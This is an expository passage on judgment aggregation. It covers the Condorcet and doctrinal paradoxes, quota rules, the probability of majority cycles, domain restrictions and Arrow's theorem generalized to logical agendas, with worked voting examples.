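The best-known failure needs only three voters, with the rankings abc, bca and cab. This is the *Condorcet profile*:

| Voter | aPb | bPc | aPc |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | yes | yes | yes |
| bca | no | yes | no |
| cab | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Rejecting aPc means accepting cPa, so the majority set is the cycle {aPb, bPc, cPa}. Each of its members has two votes out of three. In the seven-voter profile above, several rules could overrule one majority because it was smaller than the others. Here the majorities are equal, and any ranking rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike must return a tie.

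If we relabel the columns p, q and "p and q", the same pattern of answers describes a court like the one in Dietrich's example, as Endriss shows. Majorities accept both conditions for liability, p and q, but reject their conjunction. The court's verdict therefore depends on whether the judges vote on the two conditions or directly on liability. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discussed this example in 1986, and Kornhauser later named it the *doctrinal paradox*. List notes that Vacca had given a similar example in 1921.

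Let the *conjunction agenda* consist of p, q, "p and q" and their negations. It has three issues, as does the preference agenda for three alternatives, but the two agendas allow different answers:

| First issue | Second issue | Third issue | aPb, bPc, aPc | p, q, "p and q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | abc | rational |
| yes | yes | no | cycle | irrational |
| yes | no | yes | acb | irrational |
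| yes | no | no | cab | rational |
| no | yes | yes | bac | irrational |
| no | yes | no | bca | rational |
| no | no | yes | cycle | irrational |
| no | no | no | cba | rational |

Majority voting can produce both of the irrational combinations on the preference agenda, which are the two cycles, but only one of the four on the conjunction agenda. Every judge who accepts "p and q" also accepts p and q, so the conjunction can have a majority only if both of its parts do. This rules out every irrational combination on the conjunction agenda except "yes, yes, no".

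### When majority voting is safe

Majority voting is consistent for every odd number of voters exactly when no minimal inconsistent set has three or more members. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proved this and called the condition on the agenda the *median property*. Endriss gives a short proof in two halves.

Suppose first that every minimal inconsistent set has at most two members, but that the majority set is inconsistent. It then contains a minimal inconsistent subset. That subset cannot be a single self-contradictory proposition, since no rational voter would accept one, so it is a pair. More than half of the voters accept each member of the pair. Any two majorities overlap, so at least one voter accepts both members, which contradicts the assumption that every voter is consistent.

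For the other half, suppose that a minimal inconsistent set has three or more members, including x, y and z, and that there are three voters. One voter accepts everything in the set except x, another everything except y, and the third everything except z. Each of these positions is consistent because the set is minimal, so each voter can extend it to a rational judgment set. But x, y and z each get two votes and any other members get three, so the majority accepts the whole inconsistent set. A larger odd number of voters can be split into three groups that are as equal as possible, with each group voting like one of the three voters. Each group contains less than half of the voters, so the majority again accepts the whole set.

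The Condorcet profile applies this construction to the cycle {aPb, bPc, cPa}, with each voter rejecting a different comparison, and the doctrinal paradox applies it to {p, q, not-(p and q)}. Both agendas therefore lack the median property.

Majority voting can be consistent even when the propositions on an agenda are logically connected. Suppose a committee judges whether a tax rate should be at least 10%, at least 20% and at least 30%. Accepting a higher threshold commits a member to accepting the lower ones, but all the minimal inconsistent sets are pairs, such as accepting "at least 30%" while rejecting "at least 20%". The majority's judgments are therefore consistent for any number of members. Checking whether an agenda of complicated formulas has the median property can be very hard. Endriss and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for a complexity class that computer scientists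 believe to be harder than NP. But the property is easy to check on the preference agenda, where the cycles show that it holds for two alternatives and fails for three or more.

Dietrich and List (2007) point out in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* that two small even electorates are exceptions. With two voters, a majority requires both, so majority voting is always consistent. With four, a majority requires three, so at most one voter rejects each accepted proposition. A cycle of length three would therefore have at most three rejections in total, but each of the four voters must reject at least one link, so such a cycle is impossible. A cycle of length four is possible. If the voters' rankings are abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, then aPb, bPc, cPd and dPa have three votes each, while the other two pairs of alternatives are tied.

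### Raising and lowering the thresholds

Perhaps more than half is the wrong threshold. A *quota rule* gives every proposition p a quota $m_p$ between 1 and n, the number of voters, and accepts p if at least $m_p$ voters do. Different propositions can have different quotas. Dietrich and List proved that a quota rule is consistent exactly when every minimal inconsistent set Z with k members satisfies

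$$\sum_{p \in Z} m_p > n(k-1)$$

A consistent voter accepts at most k − 1 members of Z, so the n voters together cast at most n(k − 1) votes for its members. For the group to accept every member, each must meet its quota, which takes at least as many votes in total as the sum of the quotas. If that sum exceeds n(k − 1), the group cannot accept all of Z.

Conversely, suppose the quotas add up to n(k − 1) or less. A proposition p can lose $n - m_p$ votes and still be accepted. Across Z, these spare votes add up to at least n, so each of the n voters can reject one member of Z without pushing any member below its quota. Each voter remains consistent, and the group accepts all of Z.

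A group that wants a full ranking must also decide every issue. If s of the n voters accept p, the other n − s accept its negation. For exactly one of the two propositions to meet its quota whatever s is, the two quotas must add up to n + 1. When n is odd, majority voting satisfies this condition with a quota of (n + 1)/2 for each proposition.

These requirements conflict on the preference agenda. The cycle {aPb, bPc, cPa} has three members, so its quotas must add up to at least 2n + 1, and so must those of the opposite cycle, {bPa, cPb, aPc}. The six quotas must therefore total at least 4n + 2. But the quotas for each of the three issues add up to n + 1, which gives a total of only 3n + 3. This is less than 4n + 2 whenever there are two or more voters, so no complete quota rule is consistent. Because the argument allows the six quotas to differ, it also excludes rules that favour an incumbent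 or require a larger majority for certain comparisons.

Exactly one quota rule is complete and consistent on the conjunction agenda. The pair {"p and q", not-p} requires the quota for "p and q" to be at least as high as the quota for p, and the same goes for q. The set {p, q, not-(p and q)} requires the quotas for p and q to add up to at least n plus the quota for "p and q". These requirements can all be met only if all three quotas equal n. A court using this rule would find a defendant liable only if every judge accepted both conditions, and a single judge could block either one.

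Dietrich and List derive this rule from an equivalent agenda about military action. A cabinet judges whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether action against it is required if it does, and whether to take action. Under the only complete and consistent quota rule, the cabinet accepts that the country has such weapons only if all ministers agree, but accepts that action should be taken if at least one minister does. They call this "a questionable aggregation rule".

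The conjunction agenda has one complete and consistent quota rule, but the preference agenda has none. Negating the three comparisons in a cycle gives the opposite cycle, so raising the quotas to block one cycle lowers the quotas for the other. Dietrich and List show that the agenda of p, q and "p if and only if q" has no complete and consistent quota rule either. For rankings, Arrow's theorem extends the problem beyond vote counting to every reasonable rule that decides each pair separately.

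If the group may leave some issues undecided, it can avoid inconsistency by setting a high quota for every proposition. When all the quotas equal m, the inequality becomes m > n − n/k, where k is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. On the preference agenda, the longest cycle runs through all the alternatives, so k is the number of alternatives. With 100 voters, the quota must be at least 67 for three alternatives, 76 for four and 91 for ten. Dietrich and List thus recover a result that Craven, and then Ferejohn and Grether, obtained for preferences in the 1970s.

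A quota high enough to guarantee consistency can stop a group from accepting what its judgments imply. For seven voters and three alternatives, the lowest such quota is five. In the seven-voter profile above, aPb and bPc meet it, but neither cPa nor aPc does. The group therefore accepts that a is better than b and that b is better than c, but makes no judgment on a and c, even though its judgments imply aPc. Dietrich and List show that, on an agenda without the median property, only a quota of unanimity guarantees that a group accepts everything its judgments imply. In the Condorcet profile, unanimity leaves the group with no judgments.

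A group can also vote on issues one at a time and accept whatever its earlier decisions imply. The result is always consistent, but it can depend on the order of the votes. In the Condorcet profile, voting on a and b and then on b and c gives the ranking abc. Voting on b and c and then on c and a gives bca, and voting on c and a and then on a and b gives cab. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the winner. Dietrich and List proved that different orders never produce opposite judgments on an issue if and only if the ordinary quota rule is consistent, so sequential voting needs the same inequality to avoid such reversals.

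### How often majorities are inconsistent

Researchers usually start estimating how likely a cycle is with a random model called *impartial culture*. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, define it for elections as a model in which each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the other voters. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, applies the same idea to the conjunction agenda by making its four rational judgment sets equally likely.

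With three voters we can simply count. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles of rankings. The majority set is a cycle only if the voters hold abc, bca and cab in some order, which gives six profiles, or the three reverse rankings, which gives six more. The probability is 12/216, or about 5.6%. On the conjunction agenda there are 64 profiles and six of them are inconsistent, which is about 9.4%. The gap grows with the number of voters:

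| Voters | Majority cycle, three alternatives | Inconsistency on p, q, "p and q" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| 101 | 8.7% | 25.0% |
| Limit | 8.8% | 25% |

A random judge accepts p half of the time, q half of the time and both a quarter of the time. In a very large court, the majority will almost certainly reject the conjunction, but p and q each have an even chance of winning a majority. Since the votes on p and q are independent, both win a majority one time in four, and the result is then almost always inconsistent, which explains the 25%.

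For rankings, two of the eight possible combinations of majority results are cycles. If the three results were independent and evenly balanced, a cycle would therefore also occur one time in four. But a voter who accepts two links of a cycle must reject the third, which creates a correlation of −1/3 between any two links and makes it less likely that all three win. Approximating the votes by a normal distribution gives the limit

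$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx 0.088$$

Caizergues and colleagues trace the formula for three alternatives to Guilbaud's work of 1952, among others.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that all judgment sets are equally likely. List shows that slight departures from this assumption can push the probability of inconsistency towards 0 or 1 as the electorate grows. In a large electorate, the majority on each issue will almost certainly take the side that a random voter is more likely to take. Inconsistency therefore becomes nearly certain if these sides are inconsistent with each other.

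On the conjunction agenda, if judges are slightly more likely to accept both p and q than to reject both, and the other two judgment sets keep their probability of 25% each, the chance of inconsistency tends to 1 as the number of judges grows. Inconsistency can be this likely even when the judges are fairly reliable. Suppose p and q are both true and each judge is right about each of them 60% of the time, independently. A judge then accepts both only 36% of the time, so a large court will almost certainly accept p and q separately and reject their conjunction.

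Cycles become nearly certain only if a random voter is more likely than not to accept each link of the same cycle. List finds this harder to achieve with a simple change. In his comparable model for elections, each voter is most likely to put the best alternative first, and cycles then disappear as the electorate grows. He warns that comparing the conditions cannot settle which paradox is more common in practice, because that depends on which opinions people actually hold.

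There is some evidence on how often cycles occur in elections. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls impartial culture highly unrealistic and cites Gehrlein and Lepelley's review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that cycles can occur but are probably not widespread. The paper also reports simulations with 15 voters in which voters and alternatives have positions in a space, as in many models of politics. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives, but only 59% of the time with 50. With more than three alternatives, majorities are inconsistent more often than these figures suggest, because the alternatives below a Condorcet winner can still form a cycle.

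### Restricting the profiles

Cycles may be rare in elections because voters' rankings share a pattern. The economist Duncan Black described the most famous such pattern in 1948. A profile of rankings is *single-peaked* if the alternatives can be arranged from left to right so that each voter has a favourite and likes the other alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. The left-to-right order must be the same for all voters, but they can disagree completely about which alternative is best.

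Suppose a, b and c are small, medium and large budgets. Single-peaked voters can rank them abc, bac, bca or cba, so none ranks b last. A cycle would need majorities for both cPa and aPb, or for both aPc and cPb. In either case, at least one voter would belong to both majorities and therefore rank b last. The Condorcet profile is not single-peaked under any arrangement of the alternatives, because each of the three is last in somebody's ranking.

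Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, generalized this argument into a condition that applies to any agenda. A profile is *value-restricted* if every minimal inconsistent set with two or more members contains two propositions that no voter accepts together. The set of propositions accepted by a majority is then consistent. If it contained a minimal inconsistent set, a majority would accept each of the two propositions, and because any two majorities overlap, some voter would accept both, which the condition rules out. The condition does not require any left-to-right order.

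For three alternatives, value-restriction means that the profile lacks at least one of the rankings abc, bca and cab, and at least one of acb, cba and bac. Any two rankings, one from each group, have exactly one alternative in the same place. For instance, acb and cab are the only rankings that put b last, so if both are missing, b is never last. Value-restriction therefore means that some alternative is never first, never in the middle or never last. This is Amartya Sen's older condition for rankings. Dietrich and List prove that the two conditions also agree for more than three alternatives, where Sen's applies to every group of three.

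Value-restriction requires less on the conjunction agenda than on the preference agenda. It holds if at least one of these is true: nobody accepts both p and q, nobody accepts only p, or nobody accepts only q. The judges can therefore hold three of the four rational judgment sets between them, whereas voters can hold at most four of the six rankings.

Value-restriction is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. If three voters have the ranking abc, one has bca and one has cab, the profile violates value-restriction, but the majority set is still the ranking abc.

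Other conditions order the voters or the propositions instead of the alternatives. A profile is *unidimensionally aligned* if the voters can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of voters, the majority on each proposition then includes the middle voter, so the majority set is that voter's judgment set. If five voters have the rankings abc, bac, bca, bca and cba, in that order, the majority set is the middle voter's ranking, bca.

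*Single-plateauedness* requires that the propositions can be ordered so that each voter accepts one unbroken stretch of them. Dietrich and List illustrate it with claims about climate change, ordered from most pessimistic to most optimistic. The majority set is consistent because some voter accepts both its leftmost and rightmost propositions, and therefore everything in between. When every voter decides every issue, single-plateauedness and unidimensional alignment are equivalent, and each implies value-restriction.

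Dietrich and List interpret such orders as a kind of agreement about what a disagreement is about. People who reach opposite conclusions may still agree on which positions are to the left or right of others. Endriss replies that restrictions on general agendas arguably lack the intuitive appeal of single-peakedness. The court example supports this objection. A left-to-right order of budgets is plausible, but value-restriction fails whenever two judges doubt different conditions for liability and a third accepts both.

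## Independence: Arrow's theorem as a result about one agenda

Under the independence axiom, the group's judgment on a proposition may depend in any way on who accepts that proposition, but not on the voters' other judgments. Quota rules satisfy the axiom because they decide each issue by counting the votes on it. On the preference agenda with three or more alternatives, the only rules that satisfy independence, respect complete agreement and always return a ranking are dictatorships. This is the strict-ranking version of the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 for rankings that allow ties. Judgment aggregation theorists have since worked out which properties of an agenda produce this version. The conjunction agenda lacks one of these properties, and a rule without a dictator satisfies the same axioms there.

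### Deciding each proposition separately

Arrow's theorem and its generalizations concern rules that return exactly one rational judgment set for every profile of rational judgment sets. The Kemeny rule sometimes returns several, so the theorems apply to it only with a tie-breaking rule.

*Independence* requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the voters' judgments on that proposition. If exactly the same voters accept p in two profiles, the group must accept p in both or in neither.

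The seven-voter profile shows that the Kemeny rule violates independence. Three voters have the ranking abc, two have bca and two have cab. Four of the seven rank c above a, but the Kemeny ranking is abc. Now suppose that every voter moves b to the bottom, so that three have acb and four have cab. The majority set is then the ranking cab, which the Kemeny rule returns, so the group's judgment on a and c changes although no voter's does.

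*Systematicity* is stronger than independence because it also requires the group to treat all propositions alike. If the voters who accept p in one profile are exactly those who accept q in another, the group must accept p in the first profile if and only if it accepts q in the second. Majority voting on each issue satisfies this axiom. A quota rule that requires more votes for some propositions than for others satisfies independence but not systematicity.

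*Unanimity preservation* requires the group to adopt a judgment set that all the voters share. It applies only when the voters agree on everything, but combined with independence it forces the group to accept any proposition that every voter accepts. Suppose that every voter accepts p but they disagree about other propositions. Now take a second profile in which they all hold the same judgment set, which contains p. By unanimity preservation, the group accepts p in the second profile. The same voters accept p in both profiles, so by independence the group must also accept p in the first.

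On the preference agenda, independence is Arrow's *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which lets the group's ranking of x and y depend only on how each voter ranks x and y. A voter's ranking of x and y is a judgment on a single issue, because rejecting xPy means accepting yPx. Dietrich and List match Arrow's other conditions in the same way. For instance, the condition that the group accept whatever every voter accepts becomes the weak Pareto principle, which requires the group to rank x above y if every voter does.

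Independence no longer matches Arrow's condition if voters can regard two alternatives as equally good. Suppose three of five voters strictly prefer x to y, the other two strictly prefer y to x, and the group accepts xRy ("x is at least as good as y"). If the three become indifferent, the only remaining strict preferences favour y. But the three still accept xRy and the other two still reject it, so independence requires the group to keep accepting it. Dietrich calls consequences of this kind absurd. Arrow's condition avoids them because it lets the group consider each voter's judgments on both xRy and yRx.

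### How a coalition's power spreads

If a voter already accepts yPz, accepting xPy commits that voter to xPz. In general, a proposition p *conditionally entails* q if p and some set Y of propositions on the agenda together entail q, where Y is consistent with p and also with not-q. The two consistency requirements exclude trivial cases, such as a set Y that entails q on its own. In the example, Y is {yPz}, which is consistent both with xPy and with zPx.

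Conditional entailments come from minimal inconsistent sets. If p and not-q belong to the same such set, then p conditionally entails q, with the rest of the set as Y. On the preference agenda the larger minimal inconsistent sets are the cycles, so each comparison in a cycle conditionally entails the reverse of every other comparison in it.

Through these logical links, voters who have power over one proposition can gain power over others. A coalition is any set of voters, and it *wins* a proposition if the group accepts that proposition whenever all the coalition's members accept it and everyone else rejects it. Under independence, a single profile of this kind is enough to determine whether a coalition wins a proposition.

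Suppose a coalition C wins aPb. Give its members the ranking abc and everyone else the ranking bca. The group accepts aPb because C wins it, and bPc because everyone accepts it. The group's judgments must form a ranking, so the group also accepts aPc. But only the members of C accept aPc, so C wins aPc too.

We can repeat this argument until we return to the comparison we started with:

| C wins | Everyone accepts | Ranking of C's members | Ranking of everyone else | So C also wins |
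|---|---|---|---|---|
| aPb | bPc | abc | bca | aPc |
| aPc | bPa | bac | cba | bPc |
| bPc | cPa | bca | cab | bPa |
| bPa | cPb | cba | acb | cPa |
| cPa | aPb | cab | abc | cPb |
| cPb | aPc | acb | bac | aPb |

A coalition that wins any one of the six comparisons therefore wins all six. Three steps extend its win from aPb to the negation of aPb.

The same method works for more alternatives. To get from aPb to cPd, for example, we can use the fact that aPb entails aPd when everyone accepts bPd, and aPd entails cPd when everyone accepts cPa. An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition to every other, including its own negation. On such an agenda, all propositions have the same winning coalitions, so a rule that satisfies independence and unanimity preservation must also satisfy systematicity. With only two alternatives, there is a single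 issue and no such chain, and majority voting satisfies all the axioms.

### Why path-connectedness is not enough

The agenda with p, q and "p if and only if q" is path-connected, but it still allows a rule without a dictator. A judgment set on this agenda is rational exactly when it accepts one or all three of the propositions. Suppose there are three voters, and the *parity rule* accepts a proposition if an odd number of them accept it. Each voter accepts an odd number of propositions, so the total number of acceptances is odd. An odd number of propositions must then have odd support, so the group accepts one or all three, and its judgment set is rational. The rule satisfies independence and unanimity preservation, but an additional vote for a proposition can cause the group to reject it.

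The parity rule fails on the preference agenda. In the Condorcet profile, with the rankings abc, bca and cab, the comparisons aPb, bPc and cPa each have two supporters, and their reverses each have one. The parity rule therefore rejects all three majority comparisons and accepts their reverses, which form the opposite cycle.

*Even-number negation* excludes parity rules. An agenda has this property if negating an even number of propositions in some minimal inconsistent set makes the set consistent. The preference agenda has it, because negating aPb and bPc in the cycle {aPb, bPc, cPa} gives {bPa, cPb, cPa}, which is the ranking cba. On the agenda with "p if and only if q", negating two members of {p, q, not-(p if and only if q)} gives another inconsistent set. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, note that it is enough to check negations of two propositions,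 because an agenda with the property always has a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when two of its members are negated.

Dokow and Holzman express the same property in linear algebra. They write each judgment set as a list of zeros and ones and require that the rational lists not be the solutions of a system of linear equations modulo 2. Each equation in such a system requires the number of accepted propositions in some group to be odd or even. The number of solutions is always a power of two. There are k! rankings of k alternatives, and when k is at least three, k! is divisible by three and so is not a power of two. The preference agenda therefore passes the test for three or more alternatives.

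### The theorem and its proof

Dietrich and List, and independently Dokow and Holzman, generalized Arrow's theorem. They proved that if an agenda is path-connected and has even-number negation, the only rules that satisfy independence and unanimity preservation are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the judgment set of one fixed voter. The preference agenda has both properties when there are at least three alternatives, so Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows.

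Dokow and Holzman also proved the converse, that if an agenda lacks either property, every group of three or more voters has a non-dictatorial rule that satisfies the axioms. Arrow's result therefore holds for these groups exactly when the agenda has both properties, and for groups of two exactly when the agenda is path-connected.

We have already used the chain of entailments to show that every proposition has the same winning coalitions, which is half of the proof. The other half is to show that one voter belongs to all of these coalitions. Endriss gives a short version for general agendas, which we can follow here with three alternatives.

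For any coalition C, exactly one of C and the coalition of all other voters wins, because if only the members of C accept aPb, all other voters accept bPa, and the group must accept exactly one of the two. The coalition of all voters wins by unanimity preservation, so the empty coalition does not.

Now take two winning coalitions, C and D, and give the voters these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking | aPb | bPc | aPc |
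|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both C and D | abc | yes | yes | yes |
| In C only | cab | yes | no | no |
| In D only | bca | no | yes | no |
| In neither | cba | no | no | no |

Exactly the members of C accept aPb and exactly the members of D accept bPc, so the group accepts both comparisons and must accept aPc. Only the voters in both coalitions accept aPc, so the overlap of two winning coalitions is also a winning coalition. The last row relies on even-number negation, since voters in neither coalition reverse two comparisons in the cycle {aPb, bPc, cPa} and still need a consistent ranking.

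We can now take the overlap of all the winning coalitions, one after another. There are finitely many, so the result is a winning coalition, and it cannot be empty. Any voter in it belongs to every winning coalition and is therefore a dictator. If this voter accepts a proposition, the voters who reject it cannot form a winning coalition, so the group accepts the proposition.

This also explains why majority voting is not a counterexample. With three voters, any two form a winning coalition, but two such coalitions can have only one voter in common, who cannot win alone. The Condorcet profile is the table above with no voters in the last row.

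### What monotonicity and unanimity contribute

Nehring and Puppe had obtained an earlier version of the theorem in a 2002 manuscript by adding monotonicity, which requires that extra support for a proposition never cause the group to reject it. Nehring and Puppe (2010) explain in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* that, with monotonicity, path-connectedness (which they call "total blockedness") is necessary and sufficient for every rule to be a dictatorship. Even-number negation is no longer needed, because monotonicity excludes parity rules.

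Nehring and Puppe argue that a rule satisfying independence but not monotonicity could hardly be of practical interest. The parity rule supports their view. But Arrow did not assume monotonicity, and Nehring's corollary for rankings did, so it was slightly weaker than Arrow's theorem for strict preferences. The later proofs do not need the assumption.

Unanimity preservation matters more. Without it, a group could always put c last and decide between a and b by majority vote. This rule satisfies independence, always returns a ranking and has no dictator, but it puts c last even if every voter puts c first. The group could also reverse one voter's ranking. The result is always a ranking, so the group's judgments are consistent, and this rule even satisfies systematicity.

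Elchanan Mossel dropped the assumption of unanimity preservation and determined all the rules for aggregating rankings that satisfy independence. Filmus (2025), in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, extended the analysis to general agendas and formalized the main results in the proof checker Lean. As an application, Filmus found all such rules for agendas on which consistency depends only on how many propositions a person accepts. The preference agenda for three alternatives is one such agenda because a voter's judgments form a ranking exactly when the voter accepts one or two of aPb, bPc and cPa.

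### A rule without a dictator on the conjunction agenda

Write r for "p and q". The conjunction agenda has three minimal inconsistent sets apart from the pairs of a proposition and its own negation, and these produce ten conditional entailments:

| Minimal inconsistent set | Conditional entailments |
|---|---|
| {r, not-p} | r → p, not-p → not-r |
| {r, not-q} | r → q, not-q → not-r |
| {p, q, not-r} | p → r, q → r, p → not-q, q → not-p, not-r → not-p, not-r → not-q |

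Some arrows lead from an accepted proposition to a rejected one. For example, if a judge thinks that p and q are not both true, accepting p commits the judge to rejecting q. But every arrow that starts from a rejection ends at another rejection, so no chain leads from not-p back to p, and the agenda is not path-connected.

This allows the power to accept a proposition to differ from the power to reject it. Suppose a court accepts each of p, q and r only if every judge accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. This *unanimity-threshold rule* is the one complete and consistent quota rule on this agenda. It has all the properties that Arrow's theorem excludes for rankings:

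- It is complete, because the court accepts either the proposition or its negation on every issue.
- It is consistent. Every judge accepts r if and only if every judge accepts p and every judge accepts q, so the court accepts r exactly when it accepts both p and q.
- It satisfies independence, because the court's judgment on each proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition.
- It preserves unanimity. If all the judges have the same judgment set, the court accepts what they accept and rejects what they reject.
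- It is not a dictatorship if there are at least two judges. Any judge who accepts p while a colleague rejects it fails to get their way.

The court accepts p only if every judge does, but it accepts not-p if even one judge does, so the rule is not systematic. On this agenda, unlike on the preference agenda, independence and unanimity preservation do not imply systematicity.

A similar rule can produce a cycle when applied to rankings. Suppose a group adopts the ranking cba by default and accepts aPb, bPc or aPc only if everyone does. If two voters have the rankings acb and bac, both accept aPc, but they disagree about the other two pairs. The group therefore accepts aPc, cPb and bPa, which form a cycle.

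The proof of Arrow's theorem also shows where the preference agenda and the conjunction agenda differ. In the table with the coalitions C and D, the four rows of answers are the four rational judgment sets on the conjunction agenda, with aPb as p, bPc as q and aPc as r. If C wins p and D wins q, their overlap must win r in a court too, and a coalition that wins r also wins p and q. We can therefore still find a smallest coalition that wins p, but it may contain several judges. A coalition that lacks one of these judges cannot win p, but it may still win not-p, so no judge in the smallest coalition has to be a dictator.

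Dokow and Holzman show that every rule satisfying independence and unanimity preservation on the conjunction agenda is a variant of the unanimity-threshold rule that requires unanimity within a fixed group of judges and ignores any others. Such a rule is called an *oligarchy*, or a dictatorship if the group has one member. If the rule must also treat all judges alike, the group has to be the whole court.

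There is therefore little room to avoid dictatorship. In the doctrinal paradox, the unanimity-threshold rule rejects both p and q, although two of the three judges accept each. Dietrich and List consider non-dictatorship arguably too weak a requirement for a democratic procedure.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule on an agenda containing p, q and "p and q" can always return a rational judgment set while treating all voters alike and satisfying systematicity. Dokow and Holzman suggest that List and Pettit may have needed such strong assumptions because the standard examples of the doctrinal paradox do not produce an impossibility under Arrow's axioms. Adding "p or q" to the conjunction agenda is enough to make dictatorships the only rules that satisfy those axioms.

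### When other propositions are relevant

Independence is harder to defend for a court than for an election. A court might take majority votes on the two conditions for liability and derive its verdict from the results. In the doctrinal paradox, it finds the defendant liable although only one of the three judges does. If the other two judges instead rejected both conditions, the court would find the defendant not liable. The same judge alone accepts liability in both cases, so this *premise-based procedure* violates independence. Its defenders would reply that the verdict should depend on the judges' reasons.

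Dietrich argues that independence treats each proposition as relevant only to itself. In a paper on relevance, Dietrich instead specifies, for each proposition p, a set R(p) of propositions relevant to it. The group's judgment on p may then depend only on individual judgments on the propositions in R(p). Judgments on those propositions must always be enough to settle whether p is true.

If R(p) contains only p, this is ordinary independence. For the court we can instead set

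$$R(p)=\{p\},\qquad R(q)=\{q\},\qquad R(r)=\{p,q\}$$

and treat the negations in the same way. The premise-based procedure satisfies the resulting axiom. At the other extreme, if every proposition is relevant to every other, the axiom excludes nothing.

Mongin (2008) weakens independence less flexibly. Mongin calls the full axiom "hardly acceptable" and applies it only to atomic propositions, which contain no logical connectives. A court's verdict on p would have to depend only on the judges' views on p, and likewise for q, but its verdict on "p and q" could depend on their views on other propositions. Mongin still derives dictatorship and blames the unanimity axiom, because people can agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons. The weakening makes no difference for rankings, where every proposition has the form xPy and is already atomic.

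For rankings, Dietrich's axiom is the same as Arrow's condition if only the voters' comparisons of x and y are relevant to the group's comparison of x and y. In that case Dietrich derives Arrow's theorem again, this time for rankings with ties as well as strict ones. To escape the theorem, one has to argue that comparisons with other alternatives are relevant too.

There is some reason to think they are, since aPb and bPc support aPc much as p and q support "p and q". But in a court case the law determines which propositions are premises, whereas in a ranking any comparison can follow from others. Dietrich's generalization of the premise-based procedure needs an order in which premises come before conclusions, and the preference agenda does not supply one. With sequential voting on the Condorcet profile, the chosen order determines the winner.

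The Borda rule uses a broader idea of relevance without any such order. An alternative's Borda points depend only on comparisons involving it. The group's ranking of x and y therefore depends only on comparisons involving x or y, as long as the method of breaking ties does too. With four alternatives, it does not matter how voters rank the other two relative to each other. But with three alternatives, every pair includes x or y, so this version of the axiom excludes no comparisons.

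Arrow had reason to resist this broader idea because, as Nehring and Puppe explain, he held that only the order of a person's preferences is meaningful, not their strength. The Borda rule, by contrast, gives more weight to a voter's preference for x over y when the voter ranks other alternatives between them. Nehring and Puppe add that deciding each issue separately requires little information and that many institutions already vote this way.

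### Manipulating the agenda

Another defence of independence is that it limits the influence of whoever sets the agenda. Suppose the seven voters have to decide only between a and c. Four prefer c, so the Kemeny rule accepts cPa. If the chair adds b to the alternatives, the Kemeny ranking becomes abc and the group accepts aPc, although no voter has changed their mind. The Borda rule and ranked pairs are open to the same manoeuvre on this profile.

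*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich 2016) studies families of rules, with one rule for each agenda the chair could choose. A family is *agenda-insensitive* if any two agendas that share a proposition lead to the same group judgment on it whenever the voters' own judgments stay the same. Dietrich proves that a family has this property if and only if every rule in it satisfies independence and the rules are coherent with each other. They are coherent if, whenever the chair adds propositions, the voters could judge them in some way that leaves the group's earlier judgments unchanged. Independence also helps prevent strategic voting.

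The defence of independence is correct that giving it up creates opportunities for manipulation. But on the preference agenda with three or more alternatives, the only agenda-insensitive rules that preserve unanimity are dictatorships. A group that wants to avoid a dictator must therefore accept some risk of manipulation, which it can only reduce, for example by limiting who may add or remove alternatives. The defence also doesn't answer the objection about relevance. If the agenda is fixed, the risk that someone will change it gives a court no reason to ignore why its judges think a defendant is liable.

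Independence also leaves some manipulation possible. Dietrich gives the example of a central bank whose three board members judge whether prices will rise:

| Member | Inflation? | Growth? | If growth, then inflation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

If the board votes on inflation directly, it concludes that prices will not rise. A chair who wants the opposite result can instead have it vote on whether there will be growth and whether growth implies inflation. The board accepts both propositions, which together imply that prices will rise. Majority voting satisfies independence on both agendas, and the two agendas have no proposition in common, so agenda-insensitivity does not rule out this manipulation.

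To prevent this as well, a family of rules would have to protect both the judgments a group makes explicitly and those its decisions imply. Dietrich shows that on any agenda with more than one issue, every rule in such a family is either a dictatorship or a constant rule, which ignores all the voters. The conjunction agenda is no longer an exception. Suppose that one of two judges accepts only p and the other only q. Under the unanimity-threshold rule the court rejects both, which implies that "p or q" is false. But both judges accept "p or q", so the court accepts it if the chair puts it to them on its own.

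## Monotonicity: three versions and where each fails

Even when a rule satisfies independence, an extra vote for a proposition can cause the group to reject it, as the parity rule shows. Monotonicity axioms rule this out. But theorists use "monotonicity" for several requirements, and a rule can satisfy one on the preference agenda while violating another.

| Version | What changes | What must stay the same |
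|---|---|---|
| Single-judgment monotonicity | One voter switches to accepting p and keeps every other judgment | The group still accepts p |
| Winner monotonicity | One voter moves a winning alternative up and keeps the order of the others | The alternative still wins |
| Isotonicity | Voters change any judgments they like, but everyone who accepted p still does | The group still accepts p |

### One judgment at a time

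Lang and colleagues study single-judgment monotonicity. Because their rules can return several judgment sets, the axiom requires that if p belongs to every set the rule returns before a voter switches to accepting p, it also belongs to every set the rule returns afterwards. The axiom applies only when the voter's new judgment set is rational.

On the preference agenda, a voter can change just one comparison only if the two alternatives are neighbours in their ranking, so the axiom covers few of the ways a voter can change their mind. With three alternatives, two of the five other rankings differ from the voter's old one in a single comparison. With four alternatives, three of the 23 others do, and with five, four of the 119.

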